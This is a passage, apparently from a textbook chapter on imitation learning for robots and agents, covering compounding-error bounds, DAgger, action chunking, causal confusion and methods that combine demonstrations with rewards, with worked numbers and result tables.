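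$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.99^t \approx 62.8$$

The copy loses about 37 of the 100 units of reward, although it agrees with the expert 99% of the time in the expert's states. Suppose instead that it can undo every error immediately, so that it loses only that step's reward for each error, and that it errs no more often in states the expert doesn't visit. Its expected loss is then $100 \times 0.01 = 1$.

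| Steps in the task | Loss if the first error is final | Loss if each error costs one step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 |

Lengthening a task from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the loss by 10 when errors are easy to undo, but by about 70 when they can't be undone. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the loss can grow with the square of the horizon, but no faster. For a deterministic expert, the proof of the upper bound takes only a few lines.

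Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the copy errs at step $t$ in the states the expert reaches, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these over all $H$ steps. Until its first error, the copy does exactly what the expert would have done. The probability that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_t$, which is at most $H\epsilon$. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, a copy that has gone wrong loses at most 1 per step. Writing $J$ for expected return,

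$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} (\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_t) \;\le\; H \times H\epsilon = H^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $H$ comes from the number of steps at which a mistake can happen, and the other from the number of remaining steps it can affect. In the example, the final bound is 100, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 100 anyway. The sum in the middle gives 50.5, which is closer to the true value of 37.

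Quadratic growth can occur without a catastrophe. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Their formula corresponds to a two-valued sequence in which one mistake inverts everything that follows until a second mistake inverts it back. With an error rate of 0.01 on correct inputs, a model that reads its own output makes about 29 mistakes in 100 items, compared with 1 if its inputs were always correct.

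### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

The bound above uses the copy's error rate in the expert's states. A better guarantee is available if the error rate is low in the states the copy itself reaches. Imagine that the learner acts for the first few steps and then hands over to the expert for the rest of the episode. Letting the learner keep control for one more step makes a difference only if it errs at that step. Let $u$ be the most that a single error can cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Extending the learner's control one step at a time, until it covers the whole episode, gives

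$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; u H \epsilon'$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the learner's average error rate in its own states.

The number $u$ measures how hard it is to recover from an error. It is 1 if the expert can correct any error immediately, and it stays small if the expert can recover within a few steps. If even the expert cannot recover from a first error, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is again quadratic in $H$.

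To make $\epsilon'$ small, the learner needs to know what the expert would do in states that the expert would never enter. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects this information in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recording, as in ordinary cloning.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy and records the states it reaches.
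3. The expert labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The learner adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and goes back to step 2.

After the last round, the designer keeps the policy that did best in validation. The expert can control some of the steps in the early rounds, so that a very poor first policy does not fill the data with irrelevant states.

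The proof depends on keeping the old data. Each round poses a new supervised problem on states determined by the learner's latest policy. Choosing the policy that would have done best on all the rounds so far is a "no-regret" strategy if the loss is strongly convex. With such a strategy, the learner's average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one policy in the sequence must then do nearly as well in the states it produces itself. Ross and colleagues show that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$, some policy falls short of the expert by at most $uH\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the best single policy's error over all the rounds. That error may be larger than a behaviour-cloned policy's, because one policy has to match the expert in states reached through the learner's mistakes as well as in those the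 expert visits. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so for deep networks the proof is only a guide.

The extra labels improved driving in one of the paper's experiments, which used the racing game Super Tux Kart. A linear controller learned to steer from 25 by 19 pixel images labelled with a human's joystick commands. The track floats in space, and performance was judged by how often the kart fell off. Cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and never after fifteen. With SMILe, an earlier method that randomly mixes the policies from successive rounds, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after twenty rounds.

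In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its clone had no examples of what to do when right against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's later training rounds included such positions, and its policy learned to get out of them. It travelled about 3,000 of the little over 4,200 units in a full level. The gain was much smaller in a handwriting task where words were read letter by letter, with DAgger getting 85.5% of letters correct against 83.6% for cloning. Each prediction changed only a small part of the next input, so there was little shift in the inputs to correct.

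### Learning from interventions

DAgger is demanding for the expert. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, point out that a person has to label every state the learner visits, including many that neither a good driver nor a good learner would ever enter. If the person labels live by steering, the car does not respond, so they react late and then overcorrect.

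Watching and taking over when necessary is more natural for a person. In human-gated DAgger, the human decides when to take control, and the learner adds only the stretches under human control to its data. They are uninterrupted demonstrations of recovery, starting from places where the learner gets into trouble. On driving tasks, human-gated DAgger also needed fewer samples than the original DAgger to reach the same performance.

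Spencer and colleagues also use the stretches where the person does nothing. If the expert lets the learner carry on, the learner's state and action were presumably good enough. If the expert steps in, the state just before was presumably bad, and the actions that follow show a way back. Their method turns these inferences into constraints on an action-value function, then uses that function to choose actions. It learned to avoid collisions, in simulation and on a real car, from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about a minute of driving. It learns something closer to an evaluation of states than to a list of actions. However, the learner aims only to be good enough that nobody intervenes, so a tolerant supervisor will leave it with a sloppy policy.

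### How much the horizon matters

For over a decade, theorists generally took the quadratic bound to mean that cloning needs far more data than interactive methods on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that this gap is often an artefact of the analysis. The older argument multiplies a per-step error rate by $H^2$. They instead considered how often the copy departs from the expert at any point in an episode, and the total log loss over the episode controls this frequency.

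A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of deterministic policies that includes the expert's, and picks one that agrees with all $n$ demonstrations. Consider a bad policy, one that would depart from the expert at least once in more than a fraction $p$ of episodes. It agrees with all $n$ demonstrations with probability at most $(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$. The chance that any bad policy in the set survives is therefore at most $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ gives $p = \log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. A departure costs at most $H$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$,

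$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; H\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The number of demonstrations needed for a given loss grows only linearly with the horizon. If the total reward of an episode is at most 1, as when the reward depends only on whether the task succeeded, the factor $H$ also disappears.

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, a horizon of 100 and 95% confidence, the bound on the loss is about 1.7 out of a possible 100. The older analysis multiplies a per-step error bound of about 0.017 by the square of the horizon, 10,000. This gives a bound of 168, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 100.

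DAgger's usual guarantee is no better here, since even with $u = 1$, putting the same per-step error into $uH\epsilon'$ gives the same 1.7. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no amount of questioning the expert can improve on log-loss cloning in general. An example is a driving task where each episode has a $1/n$ chance of being snowy throughout, and the learner has to discover which of two ways of driving works on snow. Each wrong action adds 1 to the loss and does no lasting harm. With probability of about 37%, $n$ training episodes contain no snow, whoever is driving. The learner then has to guess, which makes its overall expected loss about $0.18H/n$. Live access to the expert doesn't help in that case because the learner never gets the chance to ask about snow.

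The linear bound requires a policy that shares parameters across time steps, so that what it learns at one step carries over to the others. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, the number of combinations is $|\Pi_1|^H$, where $\Pi_1$ is the set of choices for one step. The logarithm of this number contains another factor of $H$, which makes the cloning bound quadratic again. DAgger's bound remains linear if errors are recoverable, so querying the expert can help. Knowing the transition probabilities can also help. For a deterministic expert and a finite set of states $S$, *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) gives an efficient algorithm that uses them to reduce the loss to the order of $|S|H^{3/2}/n$ without querying the expert. The paper also proves that, with three or more states, no method can improve on the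 $H^{3/2}$ dependence.

Experts who act at random are the other exception. If the walker from the opening example always takes the road, one trip is enough to copy the choice at the gate, but if the walker takes it 80% of the time, the learner has to estimate that frequency. After 100 trips the estimate is typically off by 0.04, and making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many trips. The loss for stochastic experts therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$. The loss also depends on how much the expert's random choices make the return vary. If that variation grows in proportion to the horizon, the data needed can grow with the square of the horizon.

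Foster, Block and Misra tested the theory on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on the Atari game BeamRider. They cloned trained agents on episodes of different lengths. Longer episodes did not noticeably increase the copies' loss relative to the reward at stake.

The 2024 analysis is consistent with the kart that kept falling off its track, because it assumes that the set of policies includes the expert's. A linear function of a tiny image almost certainly cannot reproduce a human driver, and the Mario clone could not see the game's internal state, which its expert used. In such cases the per-step error never reaches zero, however many demonstrations there are, and the quadratic bound still applies. Corrections from the expert are most useful when the learner cannot copy the expert perfectly even with unlimited data.

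### Continuous actions

Counting errors makes sense when actions are discrete, because a copy can choose the same chess move or next word as the expert. When actions are continuous, as in steering, a copy will almost never choose exactly the expert's angle, so it would be counted as wrong at almost every step. It is more useful in that case to measure how far the copy is from the expert and whether small deviations die away or grow.

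Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that compounding errors can grow exponentially even in systems that look easy to control. Their systems are exponentially stable, which means that the effect of a disturbance fades exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. Even so, on some of these problems the learner's error during execution is exponentially larger in the horizon $H$ than its error on the expert's data. This is true of any learner that produces a smooth policy depending only on the current state, with either no randomness or the same noise in every state.

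A one-dimensional toy version shows how a copy can destabilise a stable system. Let $x$ be the deviation from the intended course, with

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the action. Left alone, the deviation halves at each step. The expert never deviates, so every demonstration has $x = 0$ and $u = 0$, and the rule $u = kx$ fits the data perfectly for any $k$. If the learner happens to end up with $k = 0.6$, the deviation grows by 10% at each step. After 100 steps it has grown by a factor of about 13,800, so an initial slip of 0.0001 has become larger than 1.

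In the toy version, the learner could stay safe by choosing $k = 0$. Simchowitz and colleagues rule this out by constructing two systems, each with its own expert, that the learner has too few demonstrations to tell apart. Each expert's policy stabilises its own system and destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it would match neither expert's recorded actions. Any smooth policy that fits the data well makes at least one of the systems unstable. In a simulation of such a system, a policy cloned by regression drifted steadily away from the expert's path. Applying no control gave larger errors at first but smaller ones by the end.

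The result covers every method that learns from the demonstrations alone, including inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) without further interaction with the environment. Inferring a reward therefore does not solve the problem by itself. Knowing the transition probabilities or being able to try actions out does help, and most IRL methods require one or the other. If the system itself may be unstable, the exponential growth affects every kind of policy, not just smooth ones.

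These are worst cases, and real tasks may be easier. Cloning did well on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. The same paper proves that plain cloning is enough if the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the usual path.

### Acting in chunks and adding noise

Practitioners had already found ways around the problem. In action chunking, the policy looks at the state once, predicts a sequence of actions, and carries out several of them before it looks again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that long enough chunks prevent exponential growth if the system is stable without feedback. Their definition of stability compares two runs of the system, with states $x$ and $x'$ and actions $u$ and $u'$, and requires that

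$$\|x_t - x'_t\| \le C\rho^{\,t-1}\|x_1 - x'_1\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\|u_k - u'_k\|$$

for some $C \ge 1$ and some $\rho$ below 1. Both an initial difference and any later difference in actions then fade geometrically.

In the toy system, $k = 0.6$ did harm because the copy reacted wrongly to its own deviation at every step. Suppose it looks only once every eight steps, so that only the first action of each chunk reacts to the deviation. The deviation grows by a factor of 1.1 on the first step and then halves on each of the next seven, which leaves less than 1% of it. Looking less often makes this controller safer because its feedback is what makes the deviation grow. The usual explanations for chunking were that it encourages planning ahead or copes with slow computation. Zhang and colleagues don't dispute these, but their argument applies even to a simple expert whose state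 is fully visible.

Stability without feedback is a strong condition for a whole robot, since a walking robot that stops reacting falls over. It is more plausible for arms, because many of them take target positions as their actions. A fast low-level controller moves the joints to the target and holds them there, so the policy controls an arm and controller that together form a stable system.

Where the system is not stable by itself, the demonstrations have to change. In noise injection, small random disturbances push the expert off course during some demonstrations, and the recording shows how it steers back. In the toy system this would produce data with $x \neq 0$, which would determine $k$. Zhang and colleagues prove that noise of a fixed size is enough to avoid exponential growth in error, without further queries to the expert. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, noise injection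 did as well as more elaborate iterative methods. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse than simple noise, partly because its early policies were so bad that the expert was labelling unhelpful states. Pomerleau's shifted images served the same purpose, though he could compute the corrections without disturbing the driver.

### Four cloned policies on one robot arm

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, October 2026) tested how cloning improves with data on a cheap physical robot. The arm had to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket within 30 seconds while ignoring two red balls. One person recorded the demonstrations by remote control, and four kinds of policy learned from nested sets of 12 to 200 of them.

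ACT is a transformer that predicts actions in chunks of 100. Diffusion Policy generates a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from a random one, so it can represent several different ways of doing a task. Both were trained from scratch on this task. SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, which take a written instruction as well as camera images, and they had already been trained on data from many other robots. The table gives successes out of attempts.

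| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/40 | 16/40 | 2/40 | 0/20 |
| 25 | 11/40 | 28/40 | 4/40 | 6/20 |
| 50 | 18/40 | 27/40 | 21/40 | 25/50 |
| 100 | 37/40 | 30/40 | 14/40 | 6/30 |
| 200 | 35/40 | 29/40 | 15/40 | 12/30 |

Pretraining on other robots clearly helped when demonstrations were scarce. With 25 demonstrations, the pretrained model, π0.5, succeeded 70% of the time and ACT 28%. ACT was ahead with 100 and 200 demonstrations, but the differences are small enough to be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that π0.5 had lost its advantage.

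Cameras and joint sensors showed where each attempt failed. With 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed its gripper in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost its grip, and with 100 it rarely failed. With 25 or more demonstrations, π0.5 reached the ball in at least 37 of 40 attempts, and most of its remaining failures were in grasping.

A typical demonstration lasted 17 seconds, or about 514 time steps. ACT carried out all 100 actions of a chunk before taking a new observation, so it predicted only about five chunks per demonstration length. Its actions were also target joint positions, the setting where the theory predicts that chunking will work. ACT's results fit the theory but don't test it, because Cowling did not run ACT without chunks.

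The details of data preparation and training mattered as much as the amount of data. Diffusion Policy at first failed to start moving in 106 of 110 attempts. The operator had typically paused for 2.8 seconds at the start of each demonstration. At 30 frames per second, that gives about 84 examples in each demonstration in which the right action at the starting position is to stay still. After Cowling cut out the pauses, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts. (The table gives the results after this change.) SmolVLA learned from the uncut recordings and failed to start in 94 of 200 attempts, but ACT and π0.5 learned from the same recordings and always started. For π0.5, which parameters were trained made an even larger difference. Training only small added matrices, with the original weights fixed, gave 4 successes in 110 attempts, whereas training the whole part of the network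 that produces actions gave 130 in 200.

The study covers one task, one arm and one operator, who also scored the attempts and knew which policy was running. Every policy had the same number of training steps, so a model with 200 demonstrations trained on each frame about 17 times less often than a model with 12. Where a curve flattens, the cause may be too little training rather than a limit of the method. The light was also dimmer in testing than in the demonstrations. Still, 37 successes in 40 from about half an hour of recorded movement is a good result for plain copying, and any method that infers a reward would have to improve on it enough to justify the extra work.

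### Copying the wrong cue

The copies that learned to wait had picked up a real regularity in the data that was useless for the task. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine studied a related failure in 2019 and named it causal confusion. In their main illustration, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone whose input includes the light learns to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts braking almost perfectly. Its loss on the demonstrations is very low, but on the road it doesn't brake for pedestrians, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. A clone whose input leaves out the dashboard has to learn from the road, so it drives better even though it has less information.

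The expert's previous action often misleads a clone in the same way as the light. Most actions resemble the one before, so a clone that sees the previous action can score well by repeating it. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in several simulated tasks and Atari games, and the clones performed worse. Pomerleau had guarded against a version of this problem in 1988. ALVINN had an extra input unit and an extra output unit that both indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and their correct values rarely changed between images. Early in training, he set the input at random so that the network could not copy it to the output.

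More demonstrations of the same kind don't solve the problem, because the misleading cue predicts the expert's actions just as well in the new ones. The learner has to see states where the cue and the true cause imply different actions. DAgger can provide these, since a learner that brakes only when the light is on soon reaches states where the expert's label differs from its own action. De Haan and colleagues train a policy that can work with any subset of the inputs, then find out which subset to use. They do this either by asking the expert about a few well-chosen states or by running the policy with different subsets and keeping the one that earns the most reward.

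## Combining demonstrations with a known reward

Sometimes a designer can state the reward exactly, but a learner almost never earns it. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two actions, and only one sequence of choices earns a reward. There are $2^{20}$ sequences, so random play succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until the first success, every return is 0 and reinforcement learning can't tell which actions are better, whereas a single demonstration shows the whole rewarded sequence.

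Some robot tasks are nearly this hard. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026), PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method with a bonus for randomness, both scored zero on a simulated task called Unlock. The paper's method succeeded in 87.67% of attempts, but it relied on a formal specification that measures how close an attempt came to success. Demonstrations can help when nobody has written such a specification.

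### Starting from a cloned policy

The simplest approach is to clone the expert and then continue with reinforcement learning. The clone doesn't have to be good. If it gets each of the 20 choices right with probability 0.8, it completes the sequence about once in 87 attempts, and with probability 0.9 about once in 8. Either success rate can be high enough for a policy gradient to work.

DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated a top human Go player in 2016. According to Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, it first learned to predict expert moves from 30 million examples, then improved by policy gradients while playing against itself. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program of 2019, also started by imitating human players. In both cases the reward was the result of the game.

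Starting from a good clone does not protect the policy during later training. A new critic makes poor estimates, and a few updates based on them can undo much of what the clone had learned.

### Keeping the demonstrations in the replay memory

Hester and colleagues' deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD) keeps the expert's data permanently in the replay memory of a deep Q-network. Each recorded step includes the reward the expert received, which cloning would not need. Temporal-difference updates can therefore carry the reward back from the end of an episode to its beginning before the learner has ever succeeded.

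Replay alone is not enough, because the expert tries only one action in most states. The network's values for the other actions are arbitrary, and the maximum in the Q-learning target picks whichever happens to be highest. DQfD adds a loss that pushes those values down:

$$\max_a \big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the expert's action, and the margin $\ell$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. If the expert's action has an estimated value of 1 and an untried action has 3, the loss is 2.8. With the expert's action still at 1, the loss is 0 only when every other action's estimate is 0.2 or lower. The learner trains on demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates and then starts to play. The margin loss applies only to the demonstrations, not to the learner's own experience, so the learner can learn to prefer actions the expert did not take.

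One person provided the demonstrations by playing each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times. The reward was the game's score on a logarithmic scale. Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher in 41 games than a strong Q-network trained without demonstrations. The Q-network needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD beat the best human episode in 14 games, and a network trained only to imitate the human did worse than the human in every game.

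*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) dropped both the pretraining and the margin loss. Its method, RLPD, draws half of every training batch from the earlier data and half from the learner's own experience. If the memory for the 20-choice task held one demonstration and a hundred thousand failed attempts, a uniformly sampled batch would almost never contain a reward, whereas half of every RLPD batch would come from the demonstration.

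RLPD deals with arbitrary values by applying layer normalisation to the critic, which limits the magnitude of the activations in its last hidden layer. The final weights then bound every value estimate, even for actions far from the data, so the learner can still try unfamiliar actions without assigning them enormous values. On three simulated robot-hand tasks, with rewards from the simulator and only 22 human demonstrations, RLPD beat the best earlier method. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress on any of them.

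RLPD became the core of *SERL* (2024), a software package for reinforcement learning on real robots. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises RLPD's even split because it ignores which transitions would be most useful to the current policy. *TwinBridge* (2026) provides evidence that learning from a reward does not always work better than copying. It compared methods on five laboratory tasks, such as pipetting and loading tubes. HIL-SERL, which adds live human corrections to SERL, averaged 4% success, while human-gated DAgger, which only copies the corrections, averaged 76%. The TwinBridge method, which pretrains a policy and a visual reward model in a simulated copy of the laboratory, reached 98%, and 92% without the pretrained policy.

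### Penalising departures from the expert

Another option, which AlphaStar also used, is a penalty that keeps the learner close to the cloned policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ throughout training. As with the reference policies discussed earlier, the best policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the clone takes the better of two actions 1% of the time, and that action's value is higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$ the learner takes it 2.7% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.2$ about 60% of the time. If the clone never takes an action, the learner never will either, however good the action is.

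Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study from the self-driving company Waymo, used a slightly different term. They maximised

$$J(\pi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $D$ the set of demonstrations. The second term is the cloning objective, with weight $\lambda$. It applies only to recorded states, so in situations unlike the recordings the reward has most of the influence.

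The hand-written reward penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, in proportion to how far inside that margin it was. At 0.4 metres from another vehicle, for example, the reward was −0.6. The reward had no terms for progress, comfort or traffic lights, which the policy had to learn from the demonstrations.

These covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. A classifier ranked the scenes by how likely an existing planner was to have a collision or near miss. The table gives the results of training on the hardest 10%. A failure means colliding or leaving the road, and progress is the distance travelled along the route relative to the human driver's.

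| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC (reward only) | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning and SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

MGAIL is an imitation method that trains in the simulator without a reward from the designer. On the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 55% less often than cloning. Over all scenes, MGAIL failed slightly less often than the combined method, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. MGAIL also got further along the route, so part of the combined method's safety may come from driving less. However, Lu and colleagues found that a small extra reward for progress increased the distance considerably with little loss of safety.

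The other road users in the simulator replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car. In 15 of the 40 failures of the combined method that the researchers examined, the car had departed from the recording and another road user ran into it, a collision that a real driver might have braked to avoid. The same happened in 6 of 40 failures for MGAIL.

By 2026 this approach was still difficult to apply to driving. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on top of cloned driving policies as at an early stage, with unstable training and a heavy reliance on hand-designed rewards. *OPTED* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning needs many steps, and that the simulator has to render images for each one if the policy uses cameras. Instead, as in DAgger, OPTED uses a teacher to label the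 states the learner reaches, and this teacher needs no rendered images.

*AXE* (2026) uses PPO with a penalty of strength 0.02 for deviating from a cloned policy. Its planner can still drive through a red light because the labels it learned from leave out traffic lights.

### Offline reinforcement learning or cloning

Offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and their rewards, without trying out any actions. Cloning can use the same recordings, so a designer must choose between the two methods. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared them on tasks where an episode's return is at most 1, such as those where each episode either succeeds or fails.

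Let $C$ be the coverage constant of the data for the optimal policy, which is 1 if an optimal expert produced the data. With $N$ recorded steps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds on the loss are

$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N}, \qquad \text{offline: } \sqrt{\frac{C|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C|S|H}{N}$$

With 50 states, a horizon of 100 and a million recorded steps, the bound for perfect data ($C = 1$) is 0.005 for cloning and 0.076 for offline learning. If $C$ rises to 1.01, the bound for cloning rises to 0.505, while the bound for offline learning stays at 0.076. These are upper bounds, so actual losses may be smaller. But Kumar and colleagues also prove that when $C = 1$, no method that learns only from the recordings can improve on $|S|H/N$ in the worst case. Cloning achieves this, up to logarithmic factors.

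Offline learning has an advantage when the data or the task depart from this case, such as when the starting states change after the demonstrations. It also has an advantage when only a few states are critical and most actions elsewhere are harmless, as in a task with a narrow doorway between two wide rooms. The learner can use the reward to identify which deviations don't matter, whereas a clone is trained to match every action. This advantage disappears on a path along a cliff, where every state is critical. The proof for tasks with few critical states makes simplifying assumptions about coverage.

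Noisy data can help even more if they cover the states an optimal policy would visit. The bound for offline learning then grows with $\sqrt{H}$, compared with $H$ for cloning on the same amount of expert data. Offline learning can also combine the good parts of different failed attempts.

The experiments used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions the data don't support. The table gives success rates on three simulated grasping tasks with a scripted expert. The noisy data contained failed attempts, and all data sets for a given task were the same size.

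| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data, untuned | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the noisy data. Tuning mattered too, since untuned CQL was no better than cloning overall. When trained on human demonstrations of a simulated hand opening a door, cloning succeeded 86.3% of the time and tuned CQL 79.1%. In all these tasks the reward was a success signal stored with the data.

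*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. If a more elaborate method can't beat it, the data may not contain enough information for improvement, or the method may be overfitting its value estimates.

### Robots that practise after cloning

Robot policies of 2025 and 2026 often start by imitating demonstrations and then improve through practice. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at the company Physical Intelligence. The vision-language-action model first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. For each new task, it then learns from demonstrations of that task and makes its own attempts. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.

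The reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty at the end if the attempt fails. For successful attempts, the value of a state is therefore minus the number of steps left. A second network learns to predict this value from complete recorded attempts, without bootstrapping. Suppose it predicts 400 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 320. The robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50, so the advantage is +30.

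The policy is still trained by supervised learning. It learns to predict the actions in all the data, including failures, but receives an extra input that is "positive" if the action's advantage was above a threshold. Human corrections always count as positive. When the robot is deployed, the input is always set to "positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that went well in the past.

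Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour for folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains reflect both the reward and human corrections. Two other tests used no corrections. In one, which involved folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised completions per hour by about 50%. In the other, a T-shirt had to end up with its collar facing up, which the cloned policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. PPO and a method that gives more weight to high-advantage actions did much worse on the same folding data.

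Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, leave the clone unchanged and add a method called Q-Planning. It samples 32 or 64 short action sequences from the clone, scores each with a separately trained action-value function, and carries out a weighted average of them. After each round of practice, only the value function learns from the new successes and failures. The reward is 1 if the simulator or, on a real robot, a person reports that the task was completed.

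On LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, the clone succeeded 90% of the time. A value function that had seen only the demonstrations raised this to 93%, and ten rounds of practice to 99%. The gains were larger on two real tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and five rounds of 20 attempts:

| Task | Clone | Value function, before practice | After practice | Cloning its own successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
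| Stacking cups | 40% | 65% | 90% | 55% |
| Putting a card in a wallet | 25% | 40% | 80% | 30% |

The last column is the most informative comparison because it shows that further cloning on successful attempts alone helped much less. Failures contain information that cloning can't use. Averaging carries the same risk as regression did in the tree example, but on LIBERO-10 it did better than carrying out the highest-scoring sequence, an approach that levelled off at 95%. Q-Planning can't find anything the clone never attempts, so it needs a clone that succeeds at least occasionally.

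### Where the reward comes from

In a simulator, a success signal may take one line of code. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) rewards a simulated robot for lifting a cup to a height of 20 centimetres. A real robot usually has no such direct measurement, so both Amin and colleagues and Giridhar and colleagues relied on human labels. People can often recognise success without being able to write a formula for it, so these methods don't need a written reward, though they still need someone to judge every attempt.

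A success signal also arrives late. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) converts it into a reward at every step by comparing the states the policy visits with those visited in successful attempts. This provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and it sped up practice on simulated and real robots.

Other systems learn a model that scores progress from camera images. Adding the model from *DenseReward* (2026) to the success signal raised success from 60% to 80% on one real task, with about 20 practice runs, and from 40% to 70% on another, with about 10. The quality of the model matters. After 30 minutes of training on three insertion tasks, robots using the model from *Event2Reward* (2026) succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 37.8% for the best competing reward model. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) took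 its feedback from a world model, a network that predicts the results of the robot's actions. Average success on four real tasks rose from 43.4% for the cloned policy to 75.1%.

When there are demonstrations but no success signal, the remaining option is to infer the reward from the demonstrations. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) does this to improve π0.5, the pretrained robot policy from Cowling's experiment. The inferred reward gives feedback at every step. On six difficult manipulation tasks, this method maintained or improved the policy's performance. It reached at least 90% success on five of them, better than reinforcement learning from the success signal alone. The policy still had to practise, which took less than 30 minutes on a real robot.

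## Inferring a linear reward from optimal behaviour

The earliest methods for inferring a reward from demonstrations alone assume that the expert acts optimally, or nearly so, and that the reward has a simple form, usually a weighted sum of known features.

The question is older than reinforcement learning. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which costs, if any, a given controller minimises. Suppose a machine has to keep a deviation $x$ close to 0. Its action $u$ changes the deviation to $x + u$, and its controller always chooses $u = -kx$. The cost of each step is $qx^2 + u^2$, where $q$ is the weight on deviation relative to effort.

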